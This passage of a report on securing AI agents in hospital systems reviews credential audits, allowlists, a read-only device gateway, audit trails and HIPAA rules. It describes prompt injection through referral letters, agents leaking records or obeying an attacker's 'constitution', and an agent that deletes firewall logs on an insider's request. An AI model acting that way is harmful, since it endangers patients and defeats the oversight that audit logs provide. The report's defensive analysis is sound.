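| Sandbox | Separate user accounts, but no gVisor | An agent uses a permitted tool to make a clinically wrong change |
| Credential proxy | Credentials still in files, with tighter file permissions | A misled agent sends harmful requests through the proxy |
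| Network allowlist | Filtering of internet names and logs of outgoing connections | An approved service receives the wrong patient's data |
| Labels for untrusted text | Standing rules on all nine agents, but not the full system | The model follows a planted instruction anyway |

An approved destination isn't necessarily safe. For example, an allowlist that permits connections to GitHub would not distinguish an organization's own account from an attacker's, so a misled agent could send data to either. In a hospital, a pharmacy agent with permission to contact one community pharmacy could send it the wrong patient's medication list. Besides checking the destination, the software that sends the message would have to check which patient it concerns and which details the pharmacy needs.

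### Twelve credentials on one machine

The company used another AI agent, Tony, to search the nine agents' machines for exposed credentials and unsafe settings. In its first audit, on March 11, Tony found 12 credentials in a start-up file on one machine, including a GitHub access token and keys for Amazon Bedrock, the service the agents used to reach their language model.

There were three other serious findings. On two machines, other users could read the file that stored the agent's credentials. A third machine had an Amazon Bedrock key in a start-up file. Six of the nine machines had no findings above low severity.

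According to Maiti, automated procedures fixed all four serious problems the same day by removing the credentials from the start-up files and tightening the file permissions. But the procedures also saved backups of the old files, and Maiti doesn't mention replacing the exposed keys. A copied key keeps working until its owner cancels it. Four medium-severity findings, all involving files that held credentials on two machines, were still open.

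On February 16, the company had built a more secure version of its machine setup, meant to move credentials out of the start-up files, and it built another on March 9. Some credentials were still in those files at the time of the audit on March 11. Either the improvements had not reached the affected machines or old files had remained after the update. A hospital could make the same mistake by approving a secure design and assuming that every agent already uses it.

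The agent Tony needed a login for all nine machines, so an attacker who misled it could reach the whole fleet. Maiti calls Tony the highest-value target. To reduce the risk, Maiti says, the company limited what Tony's account could change and recorded Tony's actions in logs that Tony could not edit or delete. Maiti also suggests using separate systems for searching and repairs, or using scanners that aren't AI agents. An ordinary scanner seems the better choice for a hospital, since finding a key in a file doesn't require a language model, and text in the file can't make a scanner do something else.

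### How much Maiti's evidence supports

The audit is good evidence that the company had exposed credentials, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing result. It is much weaker evidence that the four layers stop attacks. Maiti gives no attack success rates with or without the layers, and says only that the labels made agents less likely to follow planted instructions "in our testing".

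Instead, the paper matches eleven cases from *Agents of Chaos* with defenses that should address them. Maiti claims coverage of all eleven in the abstract but only nine in the conclusion. The table of cases lists eight as directly mitigated. A defense only partly addresses the ninth, an agent's tendency to give in to emotional pressure. Of the other two, one lies outside the architecture and one was useful cooperation that needed no defense.

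Some of the eight are also optimistic. Maiti relies on the network allowlist and the labels for the agent that disclosed 124 email records, but the agent could still send the emails if the person asking for them used a chat service on the allowlist. The only defense listed for the agent that followed an attacker's "constitution" is the label for untrusted text, which depends on the model.

Maiti describes a 90-day deployment, but the first machine was set up on February 3, only 43 days before the paper was submitted. That left little time to show that improvements last, particularly since the first audit took place a week before submission. Maiti is vice president of trust at Commure, a health-care technology company, and the founder and chief executive of nFactor Technologies. The paper therefore describes a system its author helped to protect, and it includes no independent attack test.

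### A hospital system built around documents

Maiti's agents can still send one another messages. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *When OpenClaw Meets Hospital*, propose a stricter design in which agents communicate only by writing to shared documents. Their "agentic operating system" for hospitals is based on OpenClaw but replaces that software's broad access to the computer with fixed permissions.

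Each role, such as patient, physician or triage nurse, has its own agent, which runs under a separate Linux user account. The operating system controls which files that account can read or change. For other work, the agent uses skills, which are small programs that staff have reviewed and approved. One skill summarizes vital signs, for example, and another checks whether a patient has confirmed taking a medicine. A skill can reach the laboratory or pharmacy system through a narrow connection, but the agent has no general network access.

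If a patient's agent detects a worrying blood pressure trend, it adds an alert to the patient's record. Software then notifies the physician's agent, which reads the alert and writes a follow-up request in the care plan. Before reading and changing a patient's documents, an agent must obtain a temporary lock that keeps other agents from writing to them. In the heparin example, the lock would prevent the intake agent from changing the medication list while the ordering agent was using it.

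This arrangement makes communication between agents much easier to inspect, but it doesn't check whether an entry is true, so the false statement about apixaban could still spread.

Reviewing each skill separately can also miss risks that arise when agents combine skills in ways nobody planned. One approved skill might collect a patient's laboratory results, and another might write a message the patient's family can read. Each could be safe alone, but together they could disclose too much. The hospital could allow only approved sequences of skills for each task, but that would remove some of the flexibility that Yang, Qiu and colleagues regard as a main advantage.

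The experiment tested only how agents find information in long records. The records are organized like folders, with one for each patient and, inside it, one for each hospital stay. Every folder has a contents page with a one-sentence description of each item, written by a language model. Software first identifies the patient without using a model. The agent then reads the patient's contents page, chooses the relevant hospital stays and opens individual documents from them.

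The researchers compared this method with a conventional search by similarity of meaning, which also used hospital-stay numbers when a question included them. They asked 300 questions about 100 de-identified patients with 6,991 documents.

| Measure | Contents pages | Conventional search |
|---|---|---|
| Needed documents found, all questions | 87.7% | 87.6% |
| Retrieved documents that were needed | 77.9% | 35.2% |
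| Needed documents found, questions about one document | 87.0% | 96.0% |
| Needed documents found, questions about several hospital stays | 84.6% | 70.1% |

The contents pages worked best for questions about several stays, such as how a patient's laboratory results had changed over time. For questions about a single document, the conventional search was more likely to find the right document. On 13 of those 100 questions, the agent following the contents pages opened the emergency department's triage note instead of the discharge summary.

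Opening fewer irrelevant documents might reduce an agent's exposure to planted text and unnecessary patient details, but the experiment didn't test this. Attackers could also target the contents pages. If a misleading document caused the model to write a misleading description, agents might skip a page they needed, such as one that mentioned apixaban. One model, Kimi K2.5, wrote the descriptions, selected the documents and helped prepare the correct answers, so the results could differ with another model.

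The researchers acknowledge that the results provide much less evidence about safety enforcement than about retrieval. They didn't report any attempts to break out of an agent's account, misuse a skill or forge an entry. They also left the connection to an existing EHR for later work. That connection is essential because, without it, an agent could rely on an old medication list after a doctor has corrected the one in the EHR.

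### Redacting patient details by role

*A HIPAA-Compliant Architecture for Agentic Clinical AI Systems* (Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that focuses on disclosure. The framework uses attribute-based access control, in which software grants or denies access based on facts about the request, such as the user's role and the type of data. A pharmacist and a billing clerk could therefore receive different versions of the same discharge summary.

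The framework removes patient details that the user isn't authorized to see, once before the language model receives the text and again after it produces an answer. It finds them with pattern matching, which suits regular formats such as phone numbers, and with BERT, a small language model that can recognize names from their context. The second pass can catch details that the first one missed. The framework also records its activity in an audit trail.

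The redaction software in an earlier version, described in *Towards a HIPAA Compliant Agentic AI System in Healthcare* (2025), was tested on de-identified hospital notes. Patient details had already been removed from these notes, so a language model filled the blanks with invented ones for the software to find. Real notes contain nicknames, misspellings and unusual abbreviations, which may be harder to detect than the invented details.

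Tripathi and colleagues tested the newer framework in 107,800 runs on discharge summaries, measuring how much patient information was exposed and how useful the output remained. In their abstract, they report resilience to prompt injection and substantially less exposure, but give no rates for successful attacks or leaked information.

Redaction can also remove information needed for safe care. HIPAA's list of identifiers includes dates related to a patient's care, so strict redaction might remove the date of the last apixaban dose. The pharmacy agent needs that date to check whether heparin is safe, but it doesn't need the patient's name. Redaction rules should therefore depend on the agent's task as well as its role.

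The four designs are at different stages, and their creators measured different things.

| Design | What exists | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| Maiti's architecture | Nine partly protected agents in use; the full four layers planned | Exposed credentials and unsafe file permissions |
| Yang, Qiu and colleagues' hospital system | A research design based on OpenClaw | Whether agents found the right documents |
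| Tripathi and colleagues' framework | A research system | Exposure of patient details and usefulness of the output |
| ClinGuard | A proof of concept outside live care | Inserted faults caught and processing time |

These tests can't show which design would best protect the heparin pathway, because none traced the effect of a false letter through to a drug order. The designs also address different problems, and a hospital could combine them. For example, it could keep the pharmacy agent's key in Maiti's proxy and use ClinGuard's rules to decide which requests the proxy forwards.

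### When approval becomes routine

All these designs leave some decisions to people, and a person who approves hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them closely. Suppose a pharmacist has 100 minutes in a shift to review agents' requests. With 300 requests, that leaves 20 seconds for each. If only 30 need approval, the pharmacist has more than three minutes for each, enough to check the laboratory results or call the ward.

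Choosing the right 30 is difficult. A hospital might reasonably let an agent reschedule appointments without approval but require a signature for every drug order. Changes to the medication list should also need approval, although they can look like clerical work. Wu and colleagues let agents act independently only on defined, low-risk administrative tasks. Their software withdraws that permission and sends the remaining work to staff if it detects problems such as near misses or long delays.

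They also propose tracking how often staff override the software's warnings. A high override rate can mean that the warnings are too frequent or that staff have stopped taking them seriously, so clinicians would review any change to the thresholds before it took effect. A pharmacist who approves every request within two seconds is also a concern, because the recorded approvals are little evidence that the pharmacist checked the requests.

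Staff may look for a way around a block that keeps them from treating a patient, so blocking more requests isn't always safer. *Accessed, never disclosed* recommends an override that requires users to confirm that they need access and leaves a record. For a heparin order, the override could let a pharmacist open a missing laboratory result in an emergency without giving the pharmacy agent permanent access to more of the chart.

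Wu and colleagues plan to test human approval in a trial at Duke Health, where hospital units would start using ClinGuard at randomly chosen times. At first, the software would prepare actions without carrying them out. After that, staff would have to approve every action that affects someone outside the system, such as a referral to a nursing facility. The researchers plan to measure delays, repeated work and near misses to see whether the approvals catch mistakes or only add a step.

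## Letting agents read medical devices without operating them

A command to an infusion pump can change what flows into a patient's vein within seconds, whereas a wrong entry in a patient's record does harm only when somebody acts on it. Device readings also go out of date quickly. This morning's potassium result still belongs in the patient's history tonight, but a heart rate from ten minutes ago may be useless. Several devices report at once, so an agent has to keep track of which device each alarm came from and which patient that device is monitoring or treating.

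### What an infusion pump checks

If the pump is linked to the EHR, the nurse typically scans it too, to identify which pump should receive the order. Checking the pump's screen before pressing start can catch an order that went to the wrong pump, but not one that was already wrong when the doctor signed it.

Smart pumps have their own safeguards, which combine a drug library with software that reduces dosing errors, as Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2025) note in *Threats and Security Strategies for IoMT Infusion Pumps*. The library lists the hospital's drugs with their usual concentrations and dose limits. A nurse can override a soft limit after a warning but cannot override a hard limit.

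Suppose a pump's hard limit for heparin is 3,000 units per hour. If someone enters 16,500 instead of 1,650, the pump rejects the entry. But it accepts 1,650 for a 55-kilogram patient, although a common starting rate of 18 units per kilogram per hour is only 990 for that patient. A limit per kilogram could catch this mistake if the pump had the correct weight. Neither limit would reveal that the patient had taken apixaban that morning, because the pump doesn't check the medication list.

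### Weaknesses that pumps have without AI

An attacker may not need an agent to reach a pump. The seven studies that Yener and colleagues reviewed describe fixed passwords built into Alaris pumps, unencrypted traffic, and syringe pumps with an unsecured file-transfer service. Some medical devices still ran Windows XP. The review also cites an analysis that found known security weaknesses in 75% of more than 200,000 infusion pumps. That figure doesn't measure attacks, and it gives little indication of how many pumps an outsider could reach through a hospital's network.

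False readings are a more direct problem for an agent that only reads. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) examined 15 medical devices that use machine learning. They judged 11 susceptible to false data that an attacker injects through connected equipment, such as a glucose meter or a camera, without having to break into the device that makes the decision. An agent could likewise receive a false heart rate in a valid format, with nothing that resembles a planted instruction.

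### A gateway with no command path

IEEE 11073 Service-Oriented Device Connectivity (SDC) is a standard that lets devices from different manufacturers exchange data. It calls a device that offers data a provider and a program that uses the data a consumer. Each provider publishes a structured description of its measurements, alarms and available operations. Because SDC covers commands as well as readings, a consumer with full access could change a ventilator's settings.

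*A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (Gerlach and Fischer, 2026) describes a prototype that gives agents only part of this access. The prototype connects to the devices as an SDC consumer and to the agent as an MCP server. The agent can read a list of devices and each device's measurements, alarms and context. The context includes references to the patient and location but no clinical record.

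SDC identifies a measurement by a code, such as 150456 for heart rate. The gateway uses a mapping file to add a readable name, a unit and other details. If the file doesn't contain a code, the gateway labels the measurement as unmapped. In a test with an independent Java program standing in for a device, the gateway read all the data, but the mapping file covered none of the 11 measurement codes. A hospital would therefore have to check and extend the file for its own equipment before an agent could make much use of the measurements.

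The agent can also propose a change through a dry-run tool, which checks a request without carrying it out. For example, if an agent proposes setting a ventilator's oxygen concentration to 45%, the gateway checks that the request has the right format and names an approved ventilator, that the device's data are current, and that 45% is within the allowed range of 21% (about the level in room air) to 100%. If the request passes, the gateway returns "accepted_dry_run", with a note that nothing has been executed and that a person must approve the proposal.

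A proposal of 45% could pass the range check and still be wrong for the patient. The same check would accept 100%, although breathing high concentrations of oxygen for a prolonged period can injure the lungs.

An accepted proposal can move through the states "proposed", "policy_validated" and "pending_approval", and then become "approved", "denied" or "expired". The gateway ties it to the exact device, value and device state the agent based it on. If the device's state changes before a person decides, that person can't approve the old proposal. An approved proposal is only a record in this prototype, so a clinician would still have to change the ventilator's setting.

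### The no-execution condition

Gerlach and Fischer define safety narrowly: for every agent request, the gateway dispatches zero device operations, and the observed state of every device stays the same. For every request q and every device d, this means:

W(q) = 0 and S_d^post(q) = S_d^pre(q)

W(q) is the number of SDC operations that the request triggers. S_d^pre(q) and S_d^post(q) are the states of device d before and after it.

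The first half is the main guarantee, and the second is a cross-check that could reveal a change the counter had missed. The cross-check works only in a controlled test, because on a real ward a patient's heart rate could rise from 88 to 89 during a read request without the gateway causing it.

The gateway rejects any configuration that would enable writing, and the part that communicates with devices can only find them and read their state, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the model refusing a harmful instruction. In tests, Gerlach and Fischer requested all 12 available resources and made seven tool calls, some of them invalid. The operation counter stayed at zero and the device states didn't change. They also searched the agent-facing program files for forbidden commands and found none. They don't claim to have proved that the guarantee holds in every possible run, but it is much easier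 to check that a command function is missing than to check a model's behavior.

### What happens when readings are late or invalid

The researchers ran 14 cases with missing, invalid, delayed or reordered data, or with changing alarms. The gateway handled all of them as intended. An older update didn't replace a newer one, and a proposal based on version 1 of a device's state failed once version 2 had arrived. In one case, the gateway rejected a proposal because the reading it used was more than five seconds old.

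That limit is short compared with the time a language model can take to respond. In the agent tests, average response times ranged from 1.2 to 13.6 seconds, depending on the model and the hosting service. A reading that was current when the model received it could therefore be too old by the time the model answered. The gateway checks a proposal again, but it can't check a message that the device agent sends to another agent. In the invented four-agent system, software should attach the reading's time to every such message and discard it when the reading becomes too old.

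The gateway also depends on the timestamps and validity labels it receives. If a loose sensor sent a false but recent value without an error label, the gateway would accept it.

### How accurately models read the devices

Gerlach and Fischer tested the agents with simulated monitors and ventilators in five scenarios. The 28 tasks included listing simultaneous alarms, choosing between two similar devices, recognizing an outdated value and declining to interpret an unmapped code. Five models attempted every task three times, for 420 runs.

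| Model | Runs passed | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84 of 84 | 5.0 seconds |
| Gemma 4 26B | 84 of 84 | 1.2 seconds |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 84 of 84 | 13.6 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81 of 84 | 2.1 seconds |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 81 of 84 | 3.1 seconds |

The overall pass rate was 98.6%, and no model missed an active alarm. The six failures came from two tasks, each of which one model failed three times. They involved structured output, the fixed fields that other software reads.

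GPT-OSS correctly wrote that no alarms were active but set the field "active_alarm" to true. GPT-4.1 mini gave an acceptable answer to a task containing an embedded instruction but reported in another field that it had followed the instruction. A nurse who read GPT-OSS's sentence would be correctly informed, but an agent that used only the field would react to a false alarm. Setting the field to false during a real alarm would be more dangerous.

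This complicates the case for having agents exchange fixed fields instead of paragraphs. Fixed fields might keep out some planted text, but they need protection too. The simplest way to protect them is to have ordinary software copy the alarm status from the device. An ordinary program passed all 28 tasks in the same study, so a hospital that only wants an alarm list doesn't need a language model.

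The readable names helped somewhat. GPT-4.1 mini passed 81 of 84 runs with the full mapping and 75 with a plainer MCP version. The six extra failures came from names such as "High Heart Rate" where the test required "heart_rate". The model had found the right alarms, but software searching for the exact name would have missed them.

### What the gateway tests exclude

The no-execution condition assumes that nobody has taken over the computer running the gateway or altered its configuration. Gerlach and Fischer also exclude forged providers. The gateway compares a device's identifier with an approved list, but an impostor could copy the identifier. This omission is serious for a hospital because existing pumps and other connected equipment have weaknesses.

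The tests involved no physical device, patient or live hospital network. The design includes an infusion pump only as a possible extension. No clinicians took part, the software didn't verify the identity of the person approving a proposal, and nobody judged whether the proposals were clinically appropriate. The results support the claim that the agent can't operate a device through this gateway, but they don't show that its summaries are safe to act on.

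### How a read-only agent can still cause harm

A device agent can cause a dosing error without sending a command. Suppose a nurse pauses a heparin infusion, but the device agent reports that it is still running. A blood test then shows too little effect on clotting. The ordering agent infers that the dose is too low and drafts a higher rate, which the doctor signs. When the nurse restarts the pump at the new rate, the patient may receive too much heparin.

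More capable models still make mistakes with device data. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026) used recorded operations in *AnesTRACE* to test models on anesthesia tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored highest at extracting values from waveforms and trend plots, with 91.5% of questions correct, while Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%.

In a separate test with written patient data, the models recommended treatment at several points during an operation. Astra made major or critical safety errors in 17.5% of the rated decisions, compared with 3.4% when it made only one decision per case. An evaluator model rated the decisions. Its safety ratings for the longer cases correlated with anesthesiologists' ratings at 0.80, but its training cases overlapped with the test, so the error rates are approximate.

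Astra was also slow. One response in 20 took longer than 74.3 seconds (the 95th percentile), while the researchers' target was 30 seconds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 95th-percentile time was 14.4 seconds, but it made serious errors in 19.2% of decisions, so a faster model would solve only part of the problem.

Giving the small model Qwen3.5-9B written values instead of images reduced serious errors in single decisions from 42.7% to 27.7%. This supports the gateway's use of named measurements, but more than a quarter of the rated answers were still unsafe.

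Hospitals have a strong reason to let agents filter alarms. *SigmaMedStat* (2026) cites a hospital analysis that found an average of 350 alarms per patient per day, fewer than 7% of which were related to actual physiological changes. *Veritas-RPM* (2026) proposes using several agents to suppress false alerts from patients monitored at home. At the hospital's rate, up to about 24 alarms per patient per day would reflect a real change, and an agent that wrongly dismissed 2% of those would hide roughly one every two days. Agents should therefore add their summaries to bedside alarms without silencing them.

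### Prototypes that do control devices

Other researchers already let agents operate devices. *A Voice-Interactive Multi-Agent System for Smart Operating Rooms* (Zhou, 2026), from the surgical equipment company United Imaging Surgical, describes a system that lets staff adjust surgical lights or switch an endoscope's video source by speech. To save time, the software starts a task as soon as the model has written the task list, before it finishes the rest of its answer. A check of the finished answer would come too late to stop the action, even if the explanation contradicted the command.

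Zhou's permission rules also let every role control devices, including the default role for users whose actual role is unknown. That may be acceptable for a room light, but not for an electrosurgical unit. The reported time savings are theoretical estimates, and the system has had no large clinical trial.

Two other prototypes set treatment in simulators. In *VentAgent*, Hao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had several agents adjust six ventilator settings every 30 minutes. Among simulated patients with the most severe lung injury, the rate of dangerously acidic blood was 7.98%, compared with 36.57% for a single model given a few examples. The agents' rate was much lower, but still high for a dangerous condition. The researchers say that real use would require physical limits, such as pressure valves, that override the agents.

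*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) puts such limits in software. A language model proposes an insulin dose, and fixed rules reduce it if too much insulin would be active and cancel any extra dose when blood sugar is already low and falling fast. Sarkar claims that this makes the pump "impervious to isolated LLM hallucinations". But rules that block excessive doses don't guarantee good treatment. In simulated adults, the better of the two language models had a 1.60% rate of extremely low or high blood sugar, compared with 0.35% for a conventional controller. The conventional controller had information about meals that the models lacked, which may explain some of the gap.

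### What a future write path would have to prove

Gerlach and Fischer want to test read-only access on real SDC networks first, including during lost connections and changing alarms. Clinicians would then try the approval process before it could execute any commands. Write access would come last and would require verified identities, narrowly delegated authority, a check of the device after each command, and a risk-management process at the hospital.

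For a heparin pump, the tests would have to show that the command reached the right patient's pump and matched a current signed order. They should also cover lost confirmations. If a pump running at 1,000 units per hour carries out a command to raise the rate by 100 but its confirmation never arrives, repeating the command would raise the rate to 1,200. A command to set the rate to 1,100 would be safer, because repeating it would not change the rate further. The software should still read the pump's actual rate before trying again.

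Laboratory equipment offers two precedents for limiting an agent's commands. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a coating machine whose safety interlocks apply equally to an agent and to a person at the control panel. Similarly, an agent's command to a pump should pass through the same drug library as a nurse's entry. The coating machine's developers haven't tested its interlocks against deliberate attacks. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026), an agent working on a physics experiment needs a person's authorization for each call to certain outside instruments and has no interface to an especially hazardous oven.

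The choice of treatment also matters. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies 184 registered trials of semi-autonomous or closed-loop AI, including systems that control glucose, anesthesia or breathing. Such systems have progressed most where a stable signal, such as blood sugar or oxygen saturation, continuously shows the effect of treatment. Heparin would be a poor first choice because staff usually judge its effect from blood tests taken hours apart, so a wrong infusion rate could go undetected for much of that time.

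## Audit trails and official requirements

If a patient on heparin starts to bleed, investigators have to work backwards from the pump through every person, agent and record that influenced the infusion. A conventional EHR log shows which account opened or changed which chart, which is often enough when each account belongs to one person. When several agents contribute to an order, the log may show only that a service account read the medication list, and not which letter led to a change in the list or who started the agent.

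### What a trail has to record

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical case in which several agents work together to approve payments or update records and the outcome is wrong. Each agent handles only a small part of the task and the logs are fragmented, so nobody can easily tell which component caused the error. The agencies recommend a unified log of all exchanges between agents.

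For each step, investigators need to know who asked for the work, which agent did it and under what authority. They also need a record of the data the agent read, any messages it received, the tool call it made, whether software allowed or blocked the call, any human approval, and the resulting change. Every piece of data should have a version number, since the medication list an agent read in the morning may differ from the one in the chart that evening.

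If a doctor gives an agent a task and that agent passes part of it to another, the second agent's request may carry only the name of a service account, making it easy to lose track of who authorized it. The agencies therefore recommend that any delegation the organization hasn't approved in advance have an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. They also want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys, so that one agent can't impersonate another.

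Investigators can't rely on rerunning the agents to see what happened, because a model may act differently when given the same prompt. The audit trail therefore has to preserve each agent's output, along with the versions of its model and instructions.

### A sample trail for one heparin order

This invented audit trail follows one order for patient 4417 through the original four-agent system, in which the intake agent changes the medication list without anyone confirming the changes first.

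| Time | Who acted, and for whom | Data read or message received | Action and policy decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:10 | Intake agent, for clerk 7, task 198 | Referral letter 88, medication list version 6 | Remove apixaban: allowed, no approval needed | Medication list version 7 |
| 09:02 | Doctor 52 | Patient's chart | Request a heparin draft: allowed for this patient until 09:12 | Task 205 |
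| 09:03 | Ordering agent, for doctor 52, task 205 | Medication list version 7, weight (80 kg), blood counts | Create a draft order: allowed | Order 310 version 1, 1,440 units per hour |
| 09:06 | Doctor 52 | Order 310 version 1 | Sign: allowed | Order 310 version 2, active |
| 09:07 | Ordering agent, for doctor 52, task 205 | Order 310 version 2 | Send the reason for the order to the pharmacy agent: allowed | Message 17, stored in full |
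| 09:08 | Pharmacy agent, for the pharmacy, task 206 | Message 17, order 310 version 2, medication list version 7, laboratory results | Record "no problem found" and queue the order: allowed | Entry 64 in the verification queue |
| 09:15 | Pharmacist 19 | Order 310 version 2, queue entry 64 | Verify: allowed | Order 310 version 3, verified |

Suppose the patient had in fact taken apixaban that morning. An investigator would see that the ordering and pharmacy agents both relied on version 7 of the medication list, which the intake agent had created from letter 88. The 08:10 entry belongs to a different task and predates the doctor's request by almost an hour, so a search for order 310 alone would miss it, but the version number links it to the order.

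The trail doesn't show whether the doctor noticed that apixaban was missing, or whether the error in the letter was deliberate. No agent used the shared memory in this example. If one had, each read and write would need its own entry.

### AuditEvent and Provenance

FHIR has two resources for this kind of information. An AuditEvent is a security log entry that records what happened, when, whether it succeeded, who took part and which data were involved. It can cover reads and failed attempts as well as changes. A Provenance record describes how a particular version of a resource was produced, including its sources and who was responsible.

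In both resources, "agent" means any participant, such as a person, an organization or a device. A record can therefore list an AI agent as a device, alongside the clerk or doctor it worked for.

For the 08:10 entry, one AuditEvent would record that the intake agent opened letter 88, and another would record that it updated the medication list. The Provenance record would point to version 7 of the list, identify letter 88 as its source, and show that the intake agent acted on behalf of clerk 7.

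The FHIR specification says that the system responding to a request often creates the AuditEvent, while the program making the change often prepares the Provenance record. If that program is a misled agent, it could omit a source, such as a letter, or name the wrong one. Ordinary software should therefore fill in the Provenance record from the documents the agent actually opened.

Neither resource provides a complete format for a conversation between agents. A hospital could put message 17's number in a general-purpose AuditEvent field, but another vendor might put it elsewhere. Someone would then have to match the two logs by hand.

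### Keeping the log intact

In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them. The software around an agent, such as the FHIR server or the program that runs its tool calls, must therefore write the log entries.

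A hospital can also make changes to the log detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if the text does. The log software calculates the code for each entry from the entry itself and the previous code:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ∥ e_i)

Here e_i is the text of entry i, h_i is its code, H is the hash function, and ∥ joins the two pieces of text. If someone changes the 08:10 entry, its code no longer matches, and the chain breaks at that point.

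An intruder with full control of the log could alter an entry and recalculate every code after it. The hospital can limit this by sending the latest code to a separate system every few minutes. The intruder could then rewrite only the entries made since the last copy without being caught.

This method reveals altered entries but can't restore them, so the hospital also needs a protected copy of the log. The method can't reveal an event that the software never logged, as could happen with the MyChart flaw. The agencies suggest several independent monitoring systems that check one another. For example, ordinary software could compare every new version of an order in the EHR with the log and report any version without an entry.

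Even an intact log can mislead. An attacker who steals an agent's keys acts under its valid identity, so the entries look legitimate.

### How logs expose patient data

A detailed audit trail creates a second copy of patient data. If the log stores everything the ordering agent received, it contains the patient's notes, drugs and laboratory results. A technician who isn't allowed to open the chart might read them in the log. Even a logged search can reveal patient information, as can the stored questions in EHRAgent's memory.

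The sample trail reduces this risk by recording "medication list version 7" instead of the list's contents. An authorized investigator can open that version in the EHR if the EHR keeps old versions. Messages between agents may not exist anywhere else, so the hospital has to store them in full. It can encrypt them, keep them separate from the main log, and record who opens them.

Replacing four-digit patient numbers with their hashes offers little protection, because anyone can hash all 10,000 possible numbers and see which patient each hash belongs to. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

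### A catalogue of hospital agents

At the end of July 2026, Dhar and colleagues published a catalogue of agents to try to build such records into hospital software. It describes five types of agent, which answer questions, coordinate workflows, reconcile records, audit activity or support clinical decisions. The software assigns each task a risk level of low, medium, high or safety-critical.

Before an agent can read protected health information or act, the software checks the request against machine-enforced rules, an approach called policy-as-code. A clinician must review decision support at the two highest risk levels. The software is meant to log the patient data each agent accessed, the models and tools it used, and every policy decision. Dhar and colleagues claim that investigators could use these logs to reconstruct and justify every tool call, data access and message between agents.

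The risk rules don't list changes to a medication list, a gap that would matter in the heparin example. Triage, giving medicines, and all work in emergency or intensive care count as at least high risk. Clinical documentation elsewhere is medium risk, and any unlisted task is low risk. On an ordinary ward, removing apixaban from the list would therefore be medium risk if the hospital classed it as documentation and low risk otherwise, and neither level requires a clinician's review.

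The researchers evaluated parts of the system but not the audit trail. They used 98,952 synthetic workflow records, 12,369 synthetic triage records and a "controlled pilot" at an unnamed site to measure the accuracy of a triage model, response times and minutes saved per task. They say the new design produces denser and more structured audit trails than their previous one, but they give no figures. To test the audit trail directly, researchers could plant known faults, give the logs to investigators who didn't know about the faults, and count how many the investigators traced to the source.

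### Which official texts are binding

A hospital has to distinguish laws from proposals and advice, because all three use similar language about access and logging. The table covers the main US and EU texts, including some by NIST, the US standards agency.

| Text | Status in late 2026 | Who it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security and Privacy Rules | Binding | Hospitals, insurers and contractors that handle PHI |
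| Proposed update to the Security Rule | Not in force | The same organizations |
| Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Binding | Companies seeking approval for connected medical devices |
| FDA guidance on device cybersecurity | Recommendations | Device manufacturers |
| Joint guidance on agentic AI | Recommendations | Organizations that build or use agents |
| NIST's security controls for AI agents | In development | Organizations that build or use agents |
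| EU AI Act | Binding, but the high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of AI systems and organizations that use them |

### What HIPAA requires of agents

The technical safeguards in HIPAA's Security Rule are in section 164.312 of Title 45 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. A hospital must allow access only to people and software programs with access rights, give each user a unique name or number, and verify the identity of anyone seeking access. It must also record and examine activity in systems that contain or use electronic protected health information (PHI). Another section requires it to review those activity records regularly.

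A hospital that lets agents use its records must therefore have some audit mechanism, but the rule doesn't list what each log entry must contain. It is also unclear whether every agent needs its own identity, because the access requirement mentions software programs, while the requirement for a unique name or number applies to "users", defined as persons or entities with authorized access. Separate identities are the safer choice, because agents sharing an account would be hard to tell apart after an incident.

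The rule also requires protection for electronic PHI sent over a network, which would include messages between agents on different servers. Encryption is "addressable", meaning the hospital must use it if reasonable and appropriate, and must otherwise document why not and use a reasonable alternative if there is one.

Under the Privacy Rule, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to the minimum necessary for the purpose. This limit doesn't apply when a health-care provider requests or receives PHI for treatment, such as when a hospital asks a community pharmacy when it last dispensed apixaban. The exemption doesn't cover reading a chart within the hospital, which is a "use" of PHI, so the hospital still has to limit what its agents can read. The detailed provisions require the hospital to define access for groups of staff but don't explain how to do this for an agent that works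 for several groups.

### The delayed Security Rule update

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a proposed update to the Security Rule on January 6, 2025. It would make nearly all addressable measures mandatory. Organizations would also have to keep an inventory of their technology and a map of how electronic PHI moves through their systems, and update both at least once a year. Such a map might show that text from referral letters can reach the pharmacy agent.

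HHS has moved the expected date of its final rule overhauling the HIPAA Security Rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists it as a long-term action, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that these dates are planning estimates and that the existing rule still applies. HHS could also change the proposal before finalizing it, or never finalize it. In December 2025, more than 100 health-care organizations asked HHS to withdraw the proposal (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026).

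### Rules for connected devices

Section 524B applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A manufacturer seeking approval for one must submit a plan for handling security flaws and a list of the device's software components.

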